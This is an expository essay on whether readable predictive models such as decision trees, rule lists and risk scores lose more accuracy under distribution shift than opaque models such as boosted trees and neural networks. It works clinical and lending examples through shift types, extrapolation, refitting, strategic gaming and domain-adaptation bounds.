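# Auditable Shallow Models and Adaptive Opaque Models under Distribution Shift

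## What do auditable, robust and adaptive mean for a predictive model?

A predictive model turns facts about a case into an estimate of an outcome. A hospital enters a patient's age, blood pressure and diagnoses and gets back a risk of stroke; a lender enters a credit history and gets back a risk of default. Developers fit most of these models to past cases with known outcomes, and users apply them to new cases that may differ from the old ones. People therefore want someone other than the developer to be able to check how a model arrives at its predictions, and they want the predictions to stay good when the patients, the equipment or the disease changes.

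A common view is that these demands conflict, because models that are easy to audit break when the data change, and models that adapt to change are opaque. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly this claim, with decision trees as the brittle models and deep networks as the opaque ones. We need to define "audit", "break" and "adapt" before we can judge whether it is true.

### Six kinds of model

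The differences are easiest to see with an example patient, a 76-year-old with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), high blood pressure and diabetes, but no history of stroke or other vascular disease.

- With a decision tree, the user answers one question at each branch until reaching a leaf, which holds the prediction. An invented example: "Over 75? If not, low risk. If so, diabetic? If not, medium risk; if so, high risk." The patient lands on high risk.
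- With a rule list, the user goes down a series of if-then rules and stops at the first one that applies. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, fitted one to 12,586 people with atrial fibrillation. Its top rule gives a one-year stroke risk of 58.9% to anyone over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), and the next gives 47.8% to anyone else with a cerebrovascular disorder. The patient here matches none of the six conditions and gets the default at the bottom, 8.7%.
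- With a risk score, the user adds up points and looks up the total in a table of risks. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ for this same problem: one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or clot. The patient scores 3.
- A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves, one per feature. In a GAM for diabetes, for instance, one curve gives the contribution of blood glucose at every level, another that of age, and the prediction comes from their sum.
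- Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Tree 1 might add 0.3 for patients over 75, tree 2 might subtract 0.1 for those without diabetes, and so on to tree 500.
- In a neural network, the computer multiplies the inputs by fitted weights, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero, many times over in parallel. It then puts the results through further layers of the same kind, and none of the numbers in between has a name.

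Two readable models can give different reasons. The rule list and CHADS₂ use different facts about this patient. Blood pressure and diabetes account for two of this patient's three CHADS₂ points, but neither appears in the rule list.

The GAM has a formula that covers several of the others. As Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write it, with features $x_1$ to $x_p$ and outcome $y$,

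$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve that a person can plot, and $g$ converts a probability into a scale on which contributions add. If every curve is a staircase with a few whole-number steps, the GAM is a risk score. A GA2M adds terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps.

A shallow model, such as a tree of depth four, a short rule list or a points score, is small enough for someone to read in full. Boosted trees and neural networks are opaque because nobody can follow a prediction through all their parts. People accept the opacity for the sake of accuracy. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, judge that single trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, where random forests and boosted trees still dominate.

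### How the data can change

Here, $p(x)$ is how common each combination of inputs is, $p(y)$ is how common each outcome is, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance of an outcome given the inputs. A distribution shift is a difference in any of these between the training data and the data the model is used on.

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) gives the example of a model developed on adults and then used on children. Even if every measurement meant the same thing at every age, the model would receive combinations of inputs that were rare or absent in its training data.

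Label shift is a change in $p(y)$. In its pure form, sick patients look just as sick patients did before, but there are more or fewer of them. By Bayes' rule, everyone's odds of disease then change by the same factor. If a set of findings means a 30% risk in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same findings mean about an 8% risk in a clinic where 5% have it. Correcting a logistic model for this requires changing only the intercept, which Wan and colleagues describe as the conventional fix. However, a clinic seldom has an accurate figure for its own prevalence.

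Their hospital example is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg). Researchers developed it in secondary care and then tried it in primary care, where fewer patients have a clot. Both its sensitivity (the share of clots it detects) and its specificity (the share of clot-free patients it correctly rules out) fell. Label shift alone can't explain this, because with a fixed cut-off, sensitivity depends only on what patients with clots look like, not on how many there are. Patients with clots must also have looked different in primary care, perhaps because their clots were milder or at an earlier stage.

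Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. A model that predicts the course of Covid-19 from symptoms and scans at admission goes out of date as people get vaccinated and new variants spread, because the same symptoms and scans now lead to different outcomes. Concept shift can also have non-biological causes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 paper on cardiac monitoring, gives the example of a hospital whose staff intervene earlier, so that fewer patients in the same physiological state deteriorate.

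Nearly every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three, according to Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a set of 15 prediction tasks with shifts taken from real data. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial early-warning system, because nurses reported getting far too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests a changed mix of patients as one possible reason, but adds that even accurate alerts disrupt a hospital short of resources. With a new disease on the wards, all three quantities very likely changed.

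These definitions leave out whether the training data included cases like the new ones. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) sorts shifts on that basis. In a diversity shift, the test cases lie in a region the training data never covered. In a correlation shift, the test cases resemble the training cases, but a feature that went with one outcome now goes with another. The standard example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour predicts the label in training, but the relation reverses in the test set.

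Their measure makes the distinction exact. Let $z$ be the features that do not determine the outcome, with distribution $p$ in training and $q$ in the test. Let $S$ be the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $T$ the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz,$$

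and both run from 0 to 1. Suppose half the digits are red in both sets, and 90% of red digits carry label 1 in training but only 10% in the test, with green the mirror image. The correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. Paint every test digit blue instead, and the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift 0.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, apply the same distinction to tables, where they find correlation shift harder to picture than in images. Suppose one hospital uses its portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to move, and the table records which machine took each image. A second hospital uses its portable machine for routine checks. A model trained at the first hospital that depends on the machine column will overrate the risk of the second hospital's healthiest patients, even though the disease has not changed. Ye and colleagues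 assume that the rule from the real causes to the outcome is fixed in this way, so $p(y \mid x)$ for the whole row can stay constant while the relation between the outcome and one column reverses.

The two problems need different remedies. In a diversity shift, the training data don't cover the new region, so the model's predictions there depend on how it extrapolates. In a correlation shift, the training data cover the region but are misleading. Ye and colleagues tested methods designed for shifted data on benchmarks of both kinds, and most of the methods beat ordinary training on no more than one kind.

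### Readable, auditable and explained

"Auditable" is used for three different properties: a person can read the model, an outsider can check it, or someone can explain it after the fact. Vidal and Ferry distinguish some of these properties by the access they require. Transparency, as they use the term, assumes that the inspector has the full model, while an explanation method may only need to send queries and see the answers.

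Even the first property is not a single thing. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" names several distinct ideas, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which one they mean. He separated three forms of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model and work through a prediction by hand in reasonable time.
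- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step has a plain meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it converges to a unique solution.

A model can have one of these and lack another. A very deep tree is decomposable, since each branch is a plain condition, and each prediction follows only a short path from root to leaf, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton concluded that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For the stroke model, Letham and colleagues raised the area under the curve from 0.756 to 0.775 by averaging the predictions of many rule lists instead of using one. This area is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has a stroke above a random patient who doesn't; 0.5 is guessing. Every list in the average is still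 readable, but they say the averaged classifier is not interpretable.

A weight with a plain meaning can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model's weight linking flu vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who takes the weight at face value draws a false conclusion about vaccines, even though the model is fully transparent.

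A model is auditable here to the extent that an outsider can establish how it decides and whether it has some stated property. Small size helps only if the outsider can see the model. Rudin and colleagues count a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Their main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Only its designers know the formula, so outsiders couldn't read it even if it were a simple sum.

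Outsiders can also audit a model's performance without tracing how it makes individual predictions. They did this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs in hundreds of US hospitals, by comparing its alerts with what happened to patients. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, a validation at a large academic centre found an area under the curve of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. These results are damning, but they don't show why the model missed those patients.

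Analysts use post hoc explanation to fill that gap, building a separate account of the finished model, such as a simpler model that imitates its outputs or a map of the pixels that most affect an image classifier. Lipton saw value in this because it doesn't require giving up accuracy, but warned that people could end up optimising for explanations that are plausible but wrong. Rudin and colleagues argue that the news organisation ProPublica fitted an approximation to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the approximation, and wrongly concluded that it mattered in the same way in COMPAS itself. They add that how COMPAS does depend on race remains unclear. An explanation of this sort is a second model, so when it looks wrong, the analyst can't easily tell which of the two is at fault.

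### Holding up and being updated

A model that "copes with change" may be robust or adaptive. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when it is left unchanged. Adaptation means changing the model, or the examples it conditions on, in response to new data.

Gardner and colleagues measure robustness by the shift gap, which is a fixed model's accuracy on the shifted data minus its accuracy on data like the training data. Both accuracies are measured on cases held back from training. When they predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, a well-tuned boosted-tree model lost about six points of accuracy on patients admitted by a different route. A small gap doesn't mean a model is good. A model that predicts "no return" for everybody is useless, yet it has no gap as long as the rate of return stays the same. A fair comparison therefore has to include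 accuracy on the shifted data as well as the gap.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis study, reports tests of both robustness and adaptation in one table. To test robustness, the researchers trained a model on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it unchanged to patients from 2017–2019, with an alert at 10% risk. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did for patients from 2008–2010. They tested adaptation by retraining the model on data up to 2016 and by adding 1,500 recent patients without outcome labels.

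Adaptation needs its own score because a model can fit the newest data while getting worse on earlier data. Cho and colleagues measure both plasticity, which is the updated model's performance on the latest batch of data, and stability, which is its average performance on all the earlier batches.

Nothing in the definition of adaptation requires an opaque model. A clinic that changes the intercept of a risk score to match its own prevalence has adapted it, and the score is as readable as before. The claim therefore comes apart into two statements, which need different evidence:

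1. Shallow models lose more than opaque ones under shift.
2. Adapting a model costs auditability.

To test the first, a researcher can fit a shallow and an opaque model to the same data, freeze both, and compare their gaps and their accuracy on shifted data. The result isn't obvious, but Wan and colleagues expect concept shift to harm highly non-linear models such as neural networks most, because a simple regression averages over the details and the broad relationship it captures may still hold.

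Testing the second means updating a model and checking whether an outsider can still learn as much about it with the same effort. Here too, there is reason to expect the opposite. Rudin and colleagues see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they argue that users can troubleshoot a readable model far more easily than a black box when the data shift. If they are right, being able to audit a model helps people adapt it well.

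## Why can a shallow model fail when the data change?

A shallow model can be expected to lose accuracy when the data change because of its small size, the way trees and rules divide up cases, and the fact that people can read it. Not all of these reasons favour opaque models. Boosted trees share some of the weaknesses of single trees, and flexible models can make large errors where they have no data.

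### Hard cut-offs

Suppose a hospital's sepsis rule flags any patient with a blood lactate of 2.0 mmol/L or more. (Lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen.) The hospital then buys a new analyser that reads 0.3 higher than the old one. The rule now also flags every patient who would have read between 1.7 and 2.0 on the old machine. If 12% of patients are in that range, the rule flags an additional 12% of patients, though none of them is sicker.

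In a smooth model, the same error changes each patient's risk slightly. In a logistic model with a weight of 0.5 per mmol/L, the new analyser's shift of 0.3 mmol/L adds 0.15 to everyone's log-odds, so a patient whose risk was 20% now gets 22.5%. This only helps if doctors use the probability itself. If the hospital sets an alert at some level of risk, the smooth model has a hard cut-off too, and patients who were just below it now trigger the alert.

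A shallow tree has hard cut-offs inside the model as well as at the end. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, point out that a small change in the feature at the root can send a case into the other subtree, which is in effect a different model. If the high-lactate branch tests blood pressure and the low-lactate branch tests age, an offset of 0.3 in lactate can determine which of the two the tree uses for a patient. Boosted trees also use cut-offs, but each one usually changes the total only slightly.

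An offset does more harm when more patients are near the cut. Moshkovitz and colleagues call data $r$-separated if any two cases with different labels differ by at least $2r$ on some feature. If healthy patients never read above 1.5 and septic patients never below 2.5, the new analyser's offset would cause no mistakes with a cut at 2.0. Real data are rarely separated this well. In most of the datasets they examined, the researchers had to delete some cases, though fewer than 12%, to reach even a small separation of 0.05. They also designed a risk score that tolerates small changes in its inputs, so a designer can reduce the weakness of hard cut-offs.

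### Few features

A short rule list uses only a few facts, so it has no other inputs to compensate when a hospital records one of them differently. If the records omit hemiplegia, for example, the stroke rule list of Letham and colleagues can lower a patient's estimated risk from 58.9% to the default of 8.7%. A model with fifty inputs would probably still have some evidence of the patient's condition.

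However, every extra feature is one more thing that can change. Suppose each feature has a 5% chance of being recorded differently at the next hospital. A model that depends on a single feature then has a 5% chance of failing completely. If a model spreads its weight evenly over ten features, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them changes, but each change does only a tenth of the damage. The expected damage to the score is the same, but the larger model makes fewer wrong yes-or-no decisions, because losing a tenth of the evidence often leaves the answer unchanged. Some features do harm, though, such as which X-ray machine took the image, and a model with fewer features is more likely to leave them out.

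Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove how fragile a rule list can be when someone tampers with its inputs. They consider lists with yes-or-no features in which the first rule predicts 0 and every rule predicts the majority label of the training cases it captures. Each condition combines at most $l$ features. Let $I$ be the position of the first rule that predicts 1, and assume that some case can reach it. Of the $n$ cases, $n_+$ are positive, and the rules before $I$ capture $\bar n_+$ of those. If an adversary can flip up to $l + I - 1$ features in each case, the share of wrong predictions rises by at least

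$$\frac{n_+ - \bar n_+}{n}.$$

When every condition tests a single feature, one flip per case is enough.

The adversary can make the list wrong about every case that got past the rules before $I$, including all those it used to get right. If the case is positive, the adversary makes the first rule's condition true, and the list predicts 0. If it is negative, the adversary steers it to rule $I$, and the list predicts 1. With 1,000 patients, 300 of them positive and 20 of those caught by the rules before $I$, the error rises by at least 28 percentage points.

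This result concerns attacks, and natural shift is usually milder. An adversary picks the worst flip for each patient, whereas a new coding system changes one column the same way for everybody and harms only the patients whose prediction depends on that column. The result is also not a reason to prefer opaque models. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in linear models and cite earlier evidence that wider neural networks tend to be more vulnerable to attack.

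### The wrong shape

A class of models is misspecified if none of its members matches the true relation between inputs and outcome. Small classes are misspecified more often because they contain fewer functions. The best member of a misspecified class depends on which inputs are common, so covariate shift can make a model inaccurate even when the true relation hasn't changed.

Fit a straight line by least squares to $y = x^2$, with inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and no noise. The slope is $\mathrm{Cov}(x, x^2)/\mathrm{Var}(x) = \tfrac{1}{12} \big/ \tfrac{1}{12} = 1$, and the line passes through the means, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac13$, so it is $x - \tfrac16$. Its mean squared errors on $[0,1]$ and on $[1,2]$ are

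$$\int_0^1 \left(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\right)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{180}, \qquad \int_1^2 \left(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\right)^2 dx = \tfrac{241}{180}.$$

The error is 241 times as large on the new inputs. A quadratic fits exactly on both intervals. The line $3x - \tfrac{13}{6}$ has an error of $\tfrac{1}{180}$ on $[1,2]$, the same as the original line has on $[0,1]$, but fitting to data from $[0,1]$ will not produce it.

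Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that ordinary maximum likelihood is the best method in large samples, even under covariate shift, if the model is correctly specified. For a misspecified model, the best method is to weight each training case by how common its inputs are in the new population divided by how common they were in training. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends the same correction for medical prediction, where an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the inputs.

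Suppose the training inputs cover $[0,2]$ evenly and the model will be used only on $[1,2]$. Ordinary least squares gives $2x - \tfrac23$, with an error of $\tfrac{16}{180}$ on $[1,2]$. The correct weights are 2 above $x = 1$ and 0 below it, and they give the best line for that interval, with an error of $\tfrac{1}{180}$. If the training inputs stopped at 1, there would be no cases in $[1,2]$ to weight, and the method could not help.

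Weighting also wastes data. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) warn in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that a few large weights can greatly increase the variance of the fitted model. The usual measure is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. If 990 training patients have a weight of 0.5 and ten rare ones have a weight of 50, the 1,000 patients have an effective sample size of about 39. For moderate samples, Shimodaira therefore recommends choosing a weighting by its estimated expected loss, and the best choice is between full weights and none.

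Misspecification also affects what an auditor can learn from a readable model. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) shows that the slope of a least-squares line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true response is nonlinear. Suppose $y = x^2$ at two clinics, with inputs uniform on $[0,1]$ at the first and on $[1,2]$ at the second. The fitted slope is 1 at the first clinic and 3 at the second, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the feature matters three times as much at the second.

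Decision trees normally split on one feature at a time, so they approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase, and each step requires more leaves. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that for any fixed tree size, there are datasets with only two features and a straight-line boundary on which no tree of that size does noticeably better than guessing.

Larger models therefore have an advantage. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) argue that extra capacity brings a model closer to being well specified, making it more robust to covariate shift. This agrees with experiments on large neural networks. They add that flexible models can be misspecified too, for example when a model can represent only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. They show that an unweighted fit then tends towards the best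 approximation for the training inputs, which can differ from the best one for the new inputs.

The advantage also depends on having training data in the relevant region. The quadratic did well on $[1,2]$ because the true function happened to be quadratic. Suppose an analyst has only three training points, at 0, ½ and 1, and fits a cubic. The cubic $x^2 + x(x-\tfrac12)(x-1)$ passes through all three, but at $x = 2$ it gives 7, while the true value is 4. The misspecified line gives 1.83, which is closer.

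### Beyond the training range

A regression tree's prediction stays constant as an input moves further beyond the range of the training data. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains that a tree divides the inputs into cells and predicts a constant in each. Every case beyond that range falls into an outermost cell, so the tree returns the value it learned at the edge of the data.

A tree fitted to $y = x^2$ that cuts $[0,1]$ into four equal parts predicts 0.77 for every $x$ above 0.75, however large. The table compares its error with those of the other models, all trained on $[0,1]$.

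| Model | Prediction at $x = 2$ (truth: 4) | Mean squared error on $[1,2]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with four equal leaves | 0.77 | 3.20 |
| Tree of unlimited depth | 1 | 2.53 |
| Straight line | 1.83 | 1.34 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 0 |

Removing the depth limit helps the tree only slightly, and the line, with only two parameters, still beats it. Random forests and boosted trees also predict a constant outside the training range, because an average or sum of constants is constant. The failure is therefore common to tree-based models, including some of the most popular opaque ones.

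*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports a severe failure of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The model had to predict suitable alarm settings for a phone network. The test data included the network's most stressful day, when one feature reached 15.3, compared with a maximum of 7.5 in the training data. On two of the settings, XGBoost got an $R^2$ of −12 and −113, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting the average of the test outcomes. An $R^2$ of −113 means that the squared error was 114 times the variance of the test outcomes, so the same error gives a worse score if those outcomes hardly varied. XGBoost was the strongest model for other settings. The paper attributes the failure to extrapolation and recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely.

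As inputs move away from the training data in any direction, the predictions of a ReLU network, which only multiplies, adds and sets negative totals to zero, eventually follow a straight line. The slope of that line comes from the training data, so the predictions are good if the real trend continues and bad if it bends. A decision tree's prediction stays constant beyond the range of its training data, which can be safer. If someone types an age of 760 instead of 76, a tree treats the patient like any other very old person, while a linear model makes the contribution of age ten times too large.

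Models' errors outside their training data would matter less if they came with a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) notes that trees with constant leaves often become overconfident under shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests for this problem more broadly. It applies 12 methods to seven engineering datasets, and each method returns a range of values meant to contain the true outcome 95% of the time. The hardest tests involve concrete older than any specimen in the training data, ships faster than any in it, or a new type of engine fault.

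Eleven of the methods always gave an answer, and on average their ranges contained the truth only 40% to 75% of the time. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked. The ranges from tree-based models stopped changing when the predictions did, while those from Gaussian processes (smooth, flexible models) always contained the truth because they became twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. The twelfth method uses the same kind of weights as Shimodaira's correction. It gave no answer for 98% of the new cases outside the training range, which is reasonable when no training case resembles the new one.

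Extrapolation may explain only part of a failure. The tree-based models in *Modeling Shipping Emissions* responded too little to changed conditions, and freezing probably contributed, but its effect was too small to be the only cause. Some readable models don't freeze. A GAM with smooth curves keeps responding where a tree's predictions stay flat, and Dimitriadis and colleagues found that such a model's performance fell less than that of boosted trees in regions they had removed from the training data.

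### Refitting

Refitting a readable model to changed data can create more work for its auditor. Suppose a program builds a decision tree by putting the question that classifies the most patients correctly at the root. Among 1,000 patients, a question about age classifies 801 correctly and a question about lactate classifies 800. The hospital then replaces a few old records with new ones, and the two counts swap. The program now puts lactate at the root, which divides the patients into different groups, and it chooses every later question again for those groups. The new tree may be about as accurate as the old one, but an auditor has to read it from the beginning.

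Linear models also change, though more gradually. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the slopes of a misspecified line vary from sample to sample even when the outcomes contain no noise. The line through two points on $y = x^2$, at $x = a$ and $x = b$, has a slope of $a + b$. A sample at 0.1 and 0.5 gives a slope of 0.6, and one at 0.5 and 0.9 gives 1.4. An auditor who saw the slope more than double between updates might suspect a change in the disease, even though only the sample had changed.

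Much of the instability comes from insisting on the single best model. Replacing $K$ of $n$ cases changes any fixed model's error rate by at most $K/n$, so it changes the difference between two models by at most $2K/n$. Hsu and colleagues use this argument to show that the Rashomon set, the collection of all nearly optimal models, changes little when the data change little. If the hospital replaces 20 of its 1,000 records, the old best tree is at most four percentage points worse on the updated records than the new best one, even counting any penalty for size. The hospital may well prefer to keep the old tree, which people have already checked. The bound is useful only for small changes, because if half the records are new, it allows a gap of 100 percentage points.

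Opaque models also change when developers refit them, often in every parameter. But refitting doesn't invalidate an earlier interpretation, because nobody had interpreted the old parameters.

### Gaming a rule that people can read

The model can also cause the data to change. When its rule is published, people who want a particular decision may adjust whatever the rule measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game in which the designer first publishes a classifier. Each person then changes their features if they value a better decision more than the money or effort the change requires.

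Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores 100 or more, and people with those scores tend to repay. Approval is worth £200 to an applicant, who can raise their score with a trick that costs £10 a point and has no effect on repayment. Everyone who starts at 80 or more will now reach 100. The relationship between score and repayment is no longer the one in the training data, so this is concept shift. The rule could stay accurate if applicants could raise their scores only by paying off debts, and doing so made them more likely to repay.

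A lender who expects this can raise the cut-off to 120. People with a true score of at least 100 can afford to reach it and people below 100 can't, so the decisions are correct again. But even honest applicants must now pay for the trick if their true score is between 100 and 120. Hardt and colleagues show that a designer can efficiently compute a nearly optimal classifier of this kind when the costs have a suitable structure, while for arbitrary costs even a good approximation is computationally intractable.

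*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that a lender can make things worse by keeping its rule secret, so the fact that applicants respond to a rule is not by itself a reason to reject readable models. People who can't see the rule guess at it, for instance from the decisions their friends received, and act on the guess. Suppose the cut-off is 120, but an applicant with a true score of 105 believes it is 110. She raises her score to 110 and the lender rejects her, though she would gladly have raised it to 120 had she known. The lender chose 120 because it assumed that qualified people would reach it, but they may not if the rule is hidden.

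Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error under a hidden rule minus the error under a published one, and give a condition under which it is positive. It won't always be positive. If applicants can learn nothing about a rule and don't respond to it, the lender could keep the cut-off at 100 and avoid gaming. A lender can also show a readable model to an auditor without showing it to applicants. People can game a model only if they have both a motive and the means to change their data, so gaming is a greater concern with credit data than with a patient's lactate level.

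### A general bound

Learning theory has a result that covers several of these mechanisms at once. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class $\mathcal H$ of yes-or-no classifiers, a source distribution $D_S$ that supplies the training data, and a target distribution $D_T$ where the classifier will be used. For every $h$ in the class,

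$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the error rates on the target and the source. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ measures how differently the two distributions look to this class:

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal H} \left| \Pr_{D_S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{D_T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|.$$

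Two rules that each use a single cut on lactate disagree about exactly the patients whose lactate falls between the cuts. Half the divergence is then the largest difference between the two hospitals in the share of patients in any one lactate range. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)$ that a single classifier $h$ in the class can reach. It is large if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, or if the class is too small to express that relation.

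The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that attains $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, and the source rate is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding the target error of $h^*$ to these two terms gives the bound.

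Making the class smaller can lower the divergence but never raise it, because the divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers in the class. It can also raise $\lambda$ but never lower it, because $\lambda$ is a minimum over classifiers in the class. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) makes the corresponding point for a single distribution, that if interpretable models are a subset of a larger class, the best of them can't have a lower error than the best of the whole class.

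Two extreme classes show how much the terms can differ. The first contains only the rules "everyone has sepsis" and "nobody has sepsis". These disagree about every patient in both hospitals, so the divergence is zero. If 11% of patients have sepsis at the first hospital and 15% at the second, $\lambda$ is $0.11 + 0.15 = 0.26$. The bound for "nobody has sepsis" is then $0.11 + 0 + 0.26 = 0.37$, while its actual error at the second hospital is 0.15.

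Suppose the second class contains every possible rule, and no patient at one hospital has exactly the same features as a patient at the other. Then some pair of rules gives different predictions for every patient at the first hospital and the same predictions for every patient at the second, so half the divergence is 1. If the features determine the outcome in the same way at both hospitals, $\lambda$ is zero. The bound is at least 1, so it gives no information, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Yet a rule from this class could be right about every patient, even though the useless rule "nobody has sepsis" has a better bound.

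Estimating the divergence from data makes the bound look worse still for large classes. With $m'$ unlabelled cases from each distribution and a confidence of $1 - \delta$, Ben-David and colleagues add

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of capacity: the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. With 10,000 cases from each hospital and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.19 for single cuts on one feature, where $d = 1$, and to 1.78 for a class with $d = 100$. Neural networks can have far higher VC dimensions than that.

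A developer can't use the bound to choose between a shallow model and an opaque one. Computing $\lambda$ requires labelled cases from the target, which developers often lack when they have to choose. Even with those cases, the bound gives only an upper limit on each model's error, and the model with the higher limit may make fewer mistakes.

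## Do simple models lose more than complex ones in tests?

Few researchers have compared shallow and opaque models on the same data before and after the same shift. In 2026, Dimitriadis and colleagues wrote that it was largely unknown whether interpretable models generalise differently from black boxes under shift. Most tests cover only part of the question. Some include many real shifts but no shallow models, and others include readable models but create the shifts artificially.

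Two older arguments suggest that shallow models should do about as well as complex ones. One is that distribution shift eliminates the advantage of complex models, and the other is that complex models often have no advantage even without shift.

### Small gains that may not last

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, made the first argument. He started from the point that the early steps in building a model bring most of the gain. Suppose every feature has a correlation of $\tau$ with the outcome and $\rho$ with every other feature. His formula for the share of the outcome's variance that $d$ features leave unexplained simplifies to

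$$V(d) = 1 - \frac{d\,\tau^2}{1+(d-1)\rho}.$$

With both correlations at 0.5, the first feature explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4. Such features can't explain more than half of the variance together, however many the analyst adds.

Real data show a similar pattern. Hand chose ten datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis with the best result he could find in the literature for each. Linear discriminant analysis applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of the features. It achieved 85% to 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. On the Pima diabetes data, for example, guessing was wrong 35% of the time, the linear method 22% and the best method 20%. As Hand acknowledged, these percentages make the linear method look better than it is when errors are rare. On a dataset called Segmentation,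 it achieved 91% of the improvement but made six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%).

A complex model gets its extra accuracy from fine detail, which Hand expected to change sooner than the broad pattern. Suppose a complex model has learned a pattern that affects 10% of loan applicants. It classifies 80% of them correctly, while a simple model classifies 50% correctly. If the two models do equally well on all other applicants, the complex one is three points more accurate overall. If the pattern then disappears and both models classify half of this group correctly, the complex model loses three points and the simple one loses nothing, which leaves them equally accurate. A complex model can therefore have the larger shift gap without ending up worse. If the pattern reverses instead, the complex model classifies only 20% of the group correctly and ends up three points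 less accurate overall than the simple one.

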